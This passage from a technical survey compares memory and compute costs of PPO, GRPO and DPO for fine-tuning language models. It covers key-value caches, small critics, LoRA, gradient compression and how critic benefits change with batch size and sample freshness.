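The total is 16 bytes per parameter. The master copy is needed because a single update is often too small to change a 16-bit number. Adam uses the two averages, or moments, to set the size of each parameter's step. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the 16-byte figure, although software that keeps gradients in 32 bits needs 18 bytes. A frozen model needs only its 16-bit weights, or 2 bytes per parameter.

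With $N_{\text{ref}}$ for the size of the reference model and the other symbols as before, the memory for the models is

$$\text{bytes} \approx 16\,(N + N_V) + 2\,(N_{\text{ref}} + N_R)$$

At 7 billion parameters, each trained model takes 112 GB and each frozen one 14 GB.

| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Model memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward model | Policy, critic | Reference, reward | 252 GB |
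| PPO, rule-based verifier | Policy, critic | Reference | 238 GB |
| GRPO, reward model | Policy | Reference, reward | 140 GB |
| GRPO, rule-based verifier | Policy | Reference | 126 GB |
| GRPO, rule-based verifier, no KL penalty | Policy | None | 112 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 126 GB |
| DPO, reference probabilities computed beforehand | Policy | None | 112 GB |

GRPO with a reward model keeps three of PPO's four models but needs only 56% of the memory. The model it drops is the critic, which is trained and so takes much more memory than a frozen model. Replacing the reward model with a rule saves another 14 GB, which brings GRPO level with DPO. Counting models gives the right memory ratio for PPO and DPO (four to two) only because each method trains half of its models. A verifier that is itself a language model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB, more than everything else in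 the GRPO run combined.

None of these totals fits on one 80 GB GPU. Ordinary data parallelism doesn't help, because it puts a full copy of everything on every GPU. The method of Rajbhandari and colleagues instead splits the optimiser state, gradients and weights across the GPUs. This reduces memory per GPU in proportion to the number of GPUs, but increases communication by about 50%. PPO with a reward model needs at least four 80 GB GPUs for its models, and any version of GRPO or DPO in the table needs two.

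### Activations and the second copy of the policy

Training also has to store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass uses. These can take more memory than the model. In an example from Rajbhandari and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model needs 24 GB for its weights, gradients and optimiser state, but about 60 GB for the activations of 32 sequences of 1,000 tokens. Recomputing most of the activations instead of storing them, as in Beam's long-context training, reduces the 60 GB to about 8 GB.

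Developers can also process a few responses at a time, called a micro-batch, and add up the gradients. Activation memory then depends on micro-batch size and response length, and much less on the choice of method. DPO needs slightly more because its loss combines two responses, which the usual implementation processes together. Frozen models add little, since each layer's results can be overwritten once the next layer has used them.

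PPO and GRPO usually need another copy of the policy, because the software that generates rollouts typically holds its own 16-bit weights. This adds 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. DPO generates nothing during training, so it needs 14 GB less memory than GRPO with a rule-based verifier, though the two otherwise need the same amount.

Any estimate also needs a margin, because free memory can end up in pieces too small to use. In extreme cases, Rajbhandari and colleagues saw runs fail with over 30% of memory still free.

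### The key-value cache

The largest item that a count of models leaves out is often the key-value cache. For every token, each attention layer computes a key and a value, two vectors that later tokens use to look back at it. These are the intermediate results that generation software caches. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the size of the cache for one sequence:

$$B_{kv} = 2\, L\, n_{kv}\, d_h\, s\, w$$

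$L$ is the number of layers, $n_{kv}$ the number of key-value heads in each layer, $d_h$ the size of a head, $s$ the number of tokens and $w$ the bytes per stored number. The factor of 2 covers keys and values. In standard attention, $n_{kv}\,d_h$ equals the model width, so a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 stores 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 0.52 MB, for each token. A 2,000-token rollout takes about 1 GB. The 512 rollouts in the example batch would together take 537 GB, more than twice the memory of PPO's four models.

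Most newer models need a smaller cache. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values instead of each having its own. Llama-3-8B has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so its cache is a quarter of the size, at 0.13 MB per token or 134 GB for the same batch. DeepSeek-V2 stores a compressed vector in place of full keys and values and needs only 0.07 MB per token, even though it has 60 layers. These designs come with the pretrained model, so they usually can't be changed when choosing a fine-tuning method. The cache still grows in proportion to length, and one 32,000-token rollout takes 4.2 GB with Llama-3-8B.

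A system can generate the batch in waves instead of all at once, but each wave then has fewer responses to keep the GPUs busy, and generation is already the slowest stage. *Sparse-RL* (2026) calls this limit on simultaneous rollouts a "memory wall". Alternating between generation and training on the same GPUs reduces the memory pressure somewhat, because the cache and the activations are not needed at the same time.

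Managing the cache more efficiently saves memory without reducing quality. According to Singh, systems that reserved space for each response in advance wasted 60% to 80% of the cache, while systems that allocate it in small blocks waste less than 4%. Sharing one cached copy of the prompt within a GRPO group saves both memory and computation.

Discarding part of the cache is riskier. *How to Compress KV Cache in RL Post-Training?* (2026) reports that using a standard method to halve the cache during rollouts cut accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 74.5% to 64.3%. The policy generated its responses using half the cache, but the training step computed their probabilities from the full text, so the samples effectively came from a different policy. *Sparse-RL* proposes a correction for this mismatch, but *How to Compress KV Cache in RL Post-Training?*, which presents a rival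 method, objects that the correction often discards more than 20% of the rollouts.

### Removing or moving the frozen models

DPO can drop its reference model from memory without losing anything, because the developer can compute the reference probabilities before training and store them, one number per response. Besta and colleagues also list two DPO variants, SimPO and ORPO, whose losses don't use a reference model. Online methods generate their responses during training, so their reference probabilities can't be computed in advance. These methods can drop the reference model only by giving up the KL penalty, which is one guard against overoptimising a learned reward.

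Frozen models are easy to shrink or move, as Besta and colleagues point out, because they have no gradients or optimiser state. Storing one at 8-bit precision cuts its memory from 14 GB to 7 GB but may make its scores less accurate. A reward model can run as a separate service, which doesn't reduce the total memory but frees the training GPUs and lets several runs share one copy. Frozen models can also stay in CPU memory until the scoring stage. At 50 GB a second, moving 14 GB to the GPU takes about 0.3 seconds, which is negligible in a step that lasts minutes.

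Offloading the optimiser state is slower because Adam uses all of it at every update. The state takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 84 GB for the 7-billion-parameter policy. Rajbhandari and colleagues cite an earlier offloading system that spent up to half of its training time on transfers.

Removing both frozen models from the training GPUs only reduces PPO's memory use from 252 GB to 224 GB, so larger savings have to come from the models being trained.

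### Smaller critics

A 1-billion-parameter critic takes 16 GB instead of 112 GB, which reduces PPO's total to 156 GB, close to the 140 GB for GRPO with a reward model. However, small critics predict rewards less accurately.

Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 0.6-billion-parameter critic. The policy improved, but less than with a full-size critic. Adding a second small critic and averaging the two predictions hardly helped, because both critics started from the same pretrained model, saw the same data and so made nearly the same predictions. Averaging helped when each critic trained on a different half of the responses to every prompt. With two 1.7-billion-parameter critics, a 14-billion-parameter policy did better than with standard PPO, and peak memory was 20% lower. The 16-byte rule predicts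 a drop of nearly 40% in the memory for the policy and critics, but the measured peak probably includes activations and other items that shrink less.

Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead gave the critic more information in *Privy to the Foil*. Before evaluating a partial response, their critic reads two other rollouts for the same prompt, normally one correct and one wrong. Replacing full-size critics with ones about 80% to 85% smaller lowered average accuracy by 2.5 points for a 4-billion-parameter policy and 1.7 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. Both policies still scored higher than under ordinary PPO with a full-size critic. This approach needs several rollouts per prompt, as GRPO does, and the critic has to process longer inputs.

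### Adapters and shared backbones

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Each weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. Their shared inner dimension is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 16 means training 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. If the adapters have 1% as many parameters as a 7-billion-parameter policy, the policy needs 14 GB for its frozen weights and 1.1 GB for the adapters, compared with 112 GB for full training.

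Adapters also remove the need to store a separate reference model, since switching them off restores the starting policy. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) ran all four of PPO's models from one set of frozen weights, or backbone. One adapter set turns the backbone into the policy and another turns it into the critic. With both sets off, the backbone serves as the reference model and, through a second output layer, as the reward model. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, sharing one backbone instead of giving each model its own cut the models' memory use from 53.2 GB to 15.9 GB. The saved memory allowed a batch of four instead of one and cut the time per sample from 18.75 seconds to 6.47.

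With a shared backbone, one model has to learn to act as both policy and reward model from the same preference pairs before PPO starts, so developers cannot simply substitute a better reward model later. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the Llama model had an average win rate of 55.5% with a shared backbone and 50.7% with separate ones. A 1.3-billion-parameter model did worse with the shared backbone, at 52.3% against 56.6%, perhaps because a small model has less capacity for both tasks. Using a single adapter set for the policy and the critic saved slightly more memory, but the Llama model's win rate dropped to 46.5%, below the 48.6% of the supervised model without PPO.

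It is less clear whether adapters themselves reduce quality. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that reinforcement learning with adapters matched full training on mathematics problems, even at rank 1. Its explanation is that each rollout supplies only about one bit of information, which is whether the answer was correct. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each provides at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama has 3 million parameters. The match depends on the settings, since the best learning rate for adapters was about ten times that for full training, and adapters on the attention layers alone did worse. In supervised fine-tuning, adapters fell behind full training on very large datasets and sometimes with large batches.

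*Structure Over Scale* (2026) found a different pattern when training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. Performance was stable at low ranks, declined at 64 and collapsed at 128 and above. That sweep used one seed and the same training protocol at every rank, while Thinking Machines searched for the best learning rate at each setting. Tuning may therefore explain some of the disagreement. Both results support starting with a low rank, which also takes the least memory.

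### Compressing the gradients

An adapter limits the total change in each weight matrix to a low rank. Gradient compression keeps every large matrix trainable but stores its gradient and optimiser state in a smaller form. *LoGRA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each gradient by a thin random matrix and keeps only the result. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 64, this shrinks the stored gradient from 64 MiB to 1 MiB. (A MiB is about 5% larger than an MB, and a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB.) With a 7-billion-parameter model, average memory per training GPU fell from 31.8 GiB to 17.3 GiB, and peak accuracy was almost unchanged, at 72.3% against 72.5%. The method also trained a 27-billion-parameter model on one eight-GPU machine, where ordinary Adam ran out of memory.

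A random projection loses most of the gradient. Chung and Du (2026) published a better projection in *PocketRL* in late November, along with two other savings. They credit the original idea to an autonomous AI agent they had asked to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a single consumer GPU.

Their projection relies on a property of the gradient. For one layer, it is

$$G = \sum_t g_t\, x_t^{\top}$$

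where $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$ and $g_t$ is the gradient at its output. Every row of $G$ is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs, and in practice the inputs lie mostly along a few directions. PocketRL takes random mixtures of the inputs, extracts 128 perpendicular directions from them and stores only the gradient's components along those directions. It finds new directions every eight updates, so the total change to a matrix can exceed rank 128. In measurements on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the fitted directions kept 45% of the gradient's squared size, and random ones kept 7%. When Chung and Du swapped in random directions and changed nothing else, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 68.2% to 55.4%.

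PocketRL also replaces the 32-bit master copy with a 16-bit weight and a 4-bit remainder. Near a weight of 0.02, 16-bit numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of 0.000001 would be lost to rounding. The remainder counts sixteenths of that gap. Even a sixteenth is larger than the update, so PocketRL rounds at random, raising the count by one with a probability of about 13%. The average change then equals the update, and after enough updates the 16-bit weight itself changes. Results with the remainder were similar to those with a full 32-bit copy, while removing it lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 69.1% to 60.9%.

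Finally, generation and training share the same 16-bit weights, which removes the second copy of the policy. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the optimiser state falls from 56.7 GiB to 0.6 GiB, and the total falls from 113 GiB to 18 GiB, an 84% reduction. The 113 GiB also comes to 16 bytes per parameter, but it includes a generation copy of the weights and leaves out the gradients. Adding 16-bit gradients would raise it to about 127 GiB.

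Chung and Du then ran full training with a variant of GRPO and an answer-matching verifier for 500 updates, each on 16 prompts with eight responses per prompt. The table compares three ways of handling gradients in their own code, and accuracy is averaged over six mathematics tests.

| Gradients | Hardware | Peak memory per GPU | Time | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, with Adam | Two H100s | 74.5 GiB | 7.8 hours | $46.42 | 40.1% |
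| Random projection (LoGRA) | One RTX 5090 | 31.3 GiB | 12.3 hours | $7.93 | 41.8% |
| Fitted projection (PocketRL) | One RTX 5090 | 22.5 GiB | 7.3 hours | $4.71 | 43.0% |

A LoRA run at the same rank of 128 did not fit on the RTX 5090, a consumer card with 32 GB of memory. Six published models trained from the same starting point averaged 42.1%, although the best two reached about 45%. The cheapest of the six cost an estimated $54.

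Most of the cost saving comes from being able to use a cheaper GPU. PocketRL completes 100 updates in 1.8 hours for $4.99 on an H100, and in 2.2 hours for $1.40 on an RTX 5090. A 27-billion-parameter model fits on four RTX 5090s, where 100 updates cost $23.59. The next cheapest option, LoGRA on eight H100s, costs $102.82 but finishes in less than half the time.

Surprisingly, compressed gradients gave better accuracy than full ones. Chung and Du suggest that compression stops the policy from fitting noise in the rewards. But all three runs used the same nominal learning rate, which may not have been the best one for full gradients, so the result is stronger evidence that compression did no harm than that it helps. The tests covered only mathematics and Qwen models, and responses were limited to 3,000 tokens, which kept the cache and activations small. Long reasoning would need much more memory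 on top of the 18 GiB.

Compression could matter most for methods that use a critic, though the run didn't have one. PocketRL needs about 2.5 bytes per trained parameter, so if a critic could train equally well that way, it would add about 18 GB at 7 billion parameters instead of 112 GB. PPO with a reward model would then need about 63 GB for its models and GRPO about 46 GB, and memory would be a much weaker reason to drop the critic.

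## What a critic and fresh samples buy

A fair comparison of methods considers the compute and memory each update uses, the number of updates needed and the quality of the resulting model. A critic adds compute and memory to every update, and generating fresh rollouts usually takes most of the time in an online step. Either can be worthwhile if it reduces the number of rollouts needed for training or leads to a better model. The experiments below test this using answer matching, hidden tests or a fixed reward model, all of which are assumed to be accurate.

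### PPO and GRPO at different batch sizes

After DeepSeek-R1, most open-source developers stopped using a critic. Several later papers reported good results from bringing it back, but they typically tested only one batch size, such as 512 rollouts for VAPO and 128 for SAO. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) varied the batch size in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, which reports more than 1,200 training runs at Scale AI, 96 of them with language models. In each setting, PPO and GRPO had the same starting policy, policy objective and number of rollouts per update. They differed in how they computed advantages and in how many responses they sampled per prompt (one for PPO, usually 16 for GRPO).

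The runs covered three kinds of task:

- **Control.** A small neural network swings up a pendulum or makes a simulated runner, HalfCheetah, move forward. Episodes last 5, 25 or 200 actions, and the reward comes only at the end, as it does with most verifiers. Batches ranged from 4 to 65,536 episodes, with five seeds.
- **Maths.** A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answers problems in a single turn and an answer matcher marks them. Batches ranged from 4 to 4,096 rollouts, with three seeds.
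- **Terminal work.** A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model runs shell commands for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests check the result. Batches were 128, 512 or 2,048 rollouts, with one seed.

Wei and colleagues also varied how much PPO relied on its critic. When $\lambda$ is below 1, PPO partly replaces the actual outcome with the critic's later predictions, which is called bootstrapping. For a response of $H$ tokens, they set

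$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}$$

The actual outcome then has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at the first token of a long response, which is 0.00005 for $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.14 for 0.5 and 0.51 for 1.5. A fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95, the value used in Tülu 3, gives the outcome practically no weight at the first of 2,000 tokens, so on long responses it relies on the critic even more than $\alpha = 0.1$ does.

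The table shows the batch size at which GRPO started leading or PPO stopped leading. A method leads if it is ahead by more than two standard errors.

| Task | Heavy reliance (α = 0.1) | Moderate (α = 0.5) | Light (α = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
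| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO leads at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Tie at 16,384 | PPO still leads |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Tie by the largest batch | PPO still leads | PPO still leads |
| Maths | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie by the largest batch |
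| Terminal work | Not run | Tie at 2,048 | Tie at 2,048 |

PPO led at the smallest batch size in every control setting except the five-action pendulum. Longer episodes and the harder control task both moved the crossover to larger batches. The language models followed the same pattern, as their average test scores show:

| Task and rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, heavy | PPO, moderate | PPO, light |
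|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Maths, 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Maths, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Maths, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Maths, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Maths, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

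In maths, the best critic raised scores by 2.7 points at a batch of 4 but made no measurable difference at 1,024. PPO with heavy reliance on the critic gained only one point between 64 and 4,096 rollouts, while GRPO gained three. On terminal tasks the critic added up to 5.9 points, but that lead also disappeared at the largest batch. The terminal figures are less certain because their error bars come from repeated tests of one trained model and leave out the variation between training runs.

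A larger batch also meant more data in these runs, because every maths run made 800 updates. The policy trained on 3,200 rollouts at a batch size of 4 and about 819,000 at 1,024. Its learning rate was the same at every batch size. A developer with a fixed number of rollouts therefore can't learn from this study whether to use them for many small updates or a few large ones.

### Why larger batches favour GRPO

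PPO and GRPO both estimate the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the expected reward fastest. The estimate can be wrong because of variance, which depends on the particular rollouts in the batch, or bias, which would remain with unlimited rollouts. Doubling the batch halves the variance but doesn't change the bias.

GRPO lowers the probability of every step in a failed response, including the useful ones. These errors largely cancel over many rollouts. Subtracting the group average shrinks the expected gradient slightly without changing its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation does change the direction somewhat, because it weights prompts differently. A critic can remove much of the variance by predicting the outcome from each point in the response. But if PPO bootstraps from a critic whose predictions are wrong, the critic's errors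 bias the gradient in the same direction in every batch.

Modern optimisers largely ignore the length of the gradient, so Wei and colleagues concentrate on its direction. They measure how well the batch's gradient estimate lines up with the true gradient by the cosine of the angle between them. Its expected value is approximately

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{B}{B + \nu}}$$

A cosine of 1 means that the directions match exactly. $B$ is the number of rollouts, and $c$ is the cosine that the method would reach with an unlimited batch. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the estimate divided by the squared length of its average. If PPO has the lower noise scale and GRPO the higher ceiling, and PPO leads at small batches, the two curves cross at

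$$B^* = \frac{\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - r\,\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{r - 1}, \qquad r = \left(\frac{c_{\text{GRPO}}}{c_{\text{PPO}}}\right)^2$$

As an invented example, suppose PPO has a ceiling of 0.8 and a noise scale of 100, while GRPO has a ceiling of 1 and a noise scale of 400. With 100 rollouts, the expected cosine is 0.57 for PPO and 0.45 for GRPO. With 1,600, it is 0.78 for PPO and 0.89 for GRPO. The two are equal at about 433 rollouts. Lighter bootstrapping brings PPO's ceiling closer to GRPO's, which shrinks the denominator and can push the crossover beyond any practical batch size.

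Harder tasks move the crossover because, by the same formula, $B^*$ rises tenfold if both noise scales do. When the total reward stays between 0 and 1, and the true gradient doesn't shrink as episodes get longer, the upper bound on the noise scale grows in proportion to the number of actions, because a single pass or fail covers more decisions. GRPO's measured noise scale in HalfCheetah was 144 with 5 actions, 1,949 with 25 and 4,032 with 200. For the pendulum it was 13, 447 and 533.

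Wei and colleagues checked the account on the control tasks, using about two million rollouts to estimate the true gradient at each checkpoint. They fitted $c$ and $\nu$ at the largest batch size and used them to predict the cosine at six smaller ones. The median error was 0.003 for HalfCheetah and 0.015 for the pendulum. In HalfCheetah, PPO's ceiling was below GRPO's at every checkpoint from update 500 on, and heavy reliance lowered it further as training went on. PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons, so the critic did not always reduce the noise.

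They did not repeat this test of the crossover formula on language models, where stale rollouts and a different optimiser weaken the link between gradient direction and progress. The training results fit the explanation, but the direct evidence for it comes from small control networks.

An earlier study, *Learning Without Critics?* (2025), tested GRPO on classical control problems and similarly found that no critic-free baseline matched a learned critic over long horizons. Critic-free methods did better where a failing episode could end early, which separates successes from failures more clearly.

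### What the critic costs and saves

In the terminal runs, PPO with moderate reliance and 128 rollouts per update scored 33.8 and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours. GRPO needed 512 rollouts and 342 GPU-hours to score 32.9. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours of preliminary critic training, which all the PPO runs shared. With that training included, a single PPO run would take about 141 GPU-hours, about 41% of GRPO's total.

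At 2,048 rollouts per update, GRPO matched both versions of PPO with 18% to 29% less compute. On these tasks, the critic therefore has to reduce the number of rollouts by more than 18% to 29% to save compute. It cut them by three quarters at the low end of the range of rollouts per update, but saved none at the high end. The critic added little compute because generation accounted for about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours. The estimate leaves out sandbox CPU time, which grows with the number of rollouts, so including it would favour the critic further.

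Two features of these critics may not carry over to other projects. They were as large as the policy, so they needed the full amount of extra memory, and Wei and colleagues did not test smaller ones. They could also see information hidden from the policy: the reference solution in maths and the grading tests in terminal work. In maths, a critic without the solution explained 53% of the variation in rewards at the last token instead of 97%, but the trained policies' test averages stayed within 0.3 points of each other. Wei and colleagues made no such comparison for terminal work, where predicting whether a long sequence of shell commands will succeed may be much harder without the tests.

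### Group size and prompts with no gradient

GRPO's batch is the number of prompts $P$ multiplied by the group size $G$. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, in *Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization*, separate the gradient's noise into variation between prompts and variation between responses to the same prompt. Ignoring the noise in the group baseline, the variance is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{PG}$$

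With the total $PG$ fixed, larger groups mean fewer prompts, so the first term grows while the second stays the same. That favours small groups. But small groups also give a less accurate baseline, and all their responses are more likely to earn the same reward. If each response is correct with probability $p$, the chance of an all-alike group, which contributes no gradient, is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

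When the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, all samples get the same reward in 66% of groups of four, 43% of groups of eight and 19% of groups of sixteen. Out of 512 rollouts on such problems, about 176 would contribute to the gradient with groups of four, 292 with groups of eight and 417 with groups of sixteen. For problems solved about 50% of the time, more than 99% of groups of eight contain both correct and incorrect answers, so larger groups add little.

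This probably accounts for part of GRPO's weakness at the smallest batches. At four rollouts per update, Wei and colleagues used two prompts with two responses each. Even on problems that the policy solves half the time, both pairs would contain either two successes or two failures in a quarter of the updates, leaving the policy with no gradient. PPO doesn't have this problem, because its critic learns to predict the expected score from other prompts and earlier updates. If the critic predicts 0.1 and the response fails, the advantage is −0.1 regardless of the other responses.

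Experiments suggest the exact group size matters little once it is moderate. Wei and colleagues found that, at 4,096 rollouts, groups of 16 came within 0.015 of the best measured cosine in every setting they checked. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with groups of 4, 8 and 12. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 55.7%, 58.1% and 57.6% respectively, so going beyond eight brought no benefit. *Learning Without Critics?* reports that smaller groups did better in control tasks, but its groups mixed episodes with different starting points, which makes their average a poor baseline.

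Groups whose answers all score alike can waste a large part of a run. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half of the samples in each batch of their maths training for this reason. DAPO generates replacements, which nearly doubled generation time in measurements by Zhao and colleagues. Removing unsuitable problems before training takes less compute. Wei and colleagues sampled five answers to each maths problem from a similar model and kept only problems with one to four correct answers. A filter like this goes out of date as the policy improves, because problems near the top of the range become too easy.

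### Online and offline training at two model sizes

Researchers have disputed the value of fresh samples since soon after DPO appeared. In 2024, Xu, Fu and colleagues reported that offline DPO performed worse than PPO. Other groups improved DPO's results by collecting new preference pairs with the updated policy after each round. Most of these comparisons covered two or three methods at one model size.

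Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared eight methods in one codebase, with the same Qwen 2.5 model family, optimiser and learning rate. The offline preference methods used pairs that the models had generated from the training problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Supervised fine-tuning used the dataset's worked solutions. Li ran the online method, a version of GRPO with groups of four and no KL penalty, only at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

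| Method | Accuracy, 0.5B | GPU-hours, 0.5B | Accuracy, 1.5B | GPU-hours, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | – | 31.2% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 0.07 | 54.4% | 0.23 |
| DPO | 34.0% | 0.07 | 49.1% | 0.33 |
| IPO, a DPO variant with a squared loss | 34.5% | 0.07 | 52.2% | 0.43 |
| Online GRPO | 32.5% | 6.1 | 58.0% | 2.8 |

At 0.5 billion parameters, online training took 46 times as long as the best offline methods (183 minutes against 4) and ran on two GPUs instead of one, so it used about 90 times as many GPU-hours. The extra compute didn't improve the score, which was two points lower than IPO's. That gap may be chance, since a test of 1,319 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points at this accuracy. At 1.5 billion parameters, online training beat supervised fine-tuning by 3.6 points and DPO by 8.9, using about 12 and 8 times as many GPU-hours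 respectively.

Li's explanation is that the larger model produced enough correct solutions to learn from. The formula for all-alike groups supports this. If every problem were equally hard, 41% of groups of four would give no gradient at 20% accuracy, compared with 24% at 31% accuracy. Both figures are higher in practice because real problems vary in difficulty.

The cost ratios are a poor guide to other projects. The smaller model took more than twice as long as the larger one to train online, so something besides model size determined the time. Li's runs also used only eight prompts per update, and small batches leave GPUs mostly idle during generation. At Li's price of about $3 per GPU-hour, the 1.5-billion-parameter model cost only $8 to train online and $1 to train with DPO.

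The 8.9 points are doubtful evidence of better mathematical reasoning. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, Li measured 26.6% for the online model and 26.5% for the DPO model. Scores for five methods spanned 19 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 on MATH. Li suggests that the choice of method mainly affects tasks where the answer format matters. But at this size, strict and lenient marking of GSM8K answers differed by less than 1.5 points for the offline methods, so formatting doesn't seem to explain much. The gains may be limited to problems similar to those in training.

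The details of the online method also mattered more than the choice between online and offline. Two other versions of GRPO, which handle the probability ratio differently, scored 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5 billion parameters. The ranking also changed with model size. SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, came last among the offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters but first at 7 billion, with 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO. The study does not show where online GRPO would have ranked at 7 billion.

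### How fresh the samples need to be

Li's comparison changes both the loss and the age of the samples. Lanchantin and colleagues separated the two by using DPO throughout and varying $s$, the number of training steps between updates to the model that generates the responses. With $s = 1$, DPO is fully online. If the generating model is never updated, this is ordinary offline DPO, trained on responses from the starting policy. Anything between is *semi-online*.

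All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For maths, a program marked the answers, and each pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect response. For chat, a reward model scored the responses, and the best and worst formed the pair. The table gives accuracy on two maths tests and scores on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, and Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
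|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of the possible improvement in maths and about half in chat. Refreshing the samples every 100 steps recovered the rest in maths. In chat, that interval was too long and made training unstable, perhaps because 32 steps were enough to cover all 1,000 prompts.

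In the maths experiments, the online and semi-online runs also updated the DPO reference model, while the offline run kept it fixed. The KL penalty therefore restrained the offline policy more, which could have contributed to the gap. But the gap also appeared in chat, where every run kept the reference fixed, so fresh samples are the more likely cause.

Semi-online training reduces waiting, because all the responses for the next $s$ steps can be generated in parallel, on separate hardware if necessary. The policy still has to generate the same number of responses. Lanchantin and colleagues did not publish GPU-hours for the different intervals, so the size of the saving is unknown. The saving should be largest where a few slow responses delay each step.

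Online DPO and GRPO finished close together in maths and split the two chat benchmarks. Their updates are more alike than their loss functions suggest. Take a GRPO group of two, with one correct and one wrong response. The rewards are 1 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1 and −1. Without GRPO's division by response length, which Lanchantin and colleagues left out, the update is proportional to

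$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

The DPO gradient is this same difference multiplied by $\beta$ and a weight that falls as the policy learns to order the pair. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that a family of losses that includes DPO reduces, with fresh responses and a squared-error loss, to a standard reinforcement learning method. That method uses the average reward of the other responses as its baseline.

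Li treats the 8.9-point gap between GRPO and DPO as partial evidence that the two are not equivalent. But Li ran DPO offline, so stale samples could account for the entire gap. Lanchantin and colleagues' results make that explanation more plausible.

Fresh samples did introduce new training failures. In maths, online DPO with a fixed reference model was more likely to collapse into very short responses, and accuracy fell too. Lanchantin and colleagues also had to change a setting of the Adam optimiser to stop sudden divergence. Pairing every correct response with every wrong one, instead of using one random pair per prompt, made no substantial difference, so fresh pairs seem to matter more than using every response.

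### DPO, PPO and GRPO under one reward model

Bhaskar and colleagues compared all three update rules on chat, with the same prompts and the same reward model. The policy generated the DPO pairs once, before training, so this was offline DPO with well-matched data. Each method used almost the same amount of generation, at eight responses to each of 7,560 prompts, and ran for about 120 steps. The table shows average scores on three chat benchmarks for models that write out a plan before answering.

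| Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning only | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5 | 21.7 | 25.2 | 35.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.4 | 30.1 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8 | 25.7 | 29.4 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 21.1 | 26.9 | 34.3 | 39.2 |

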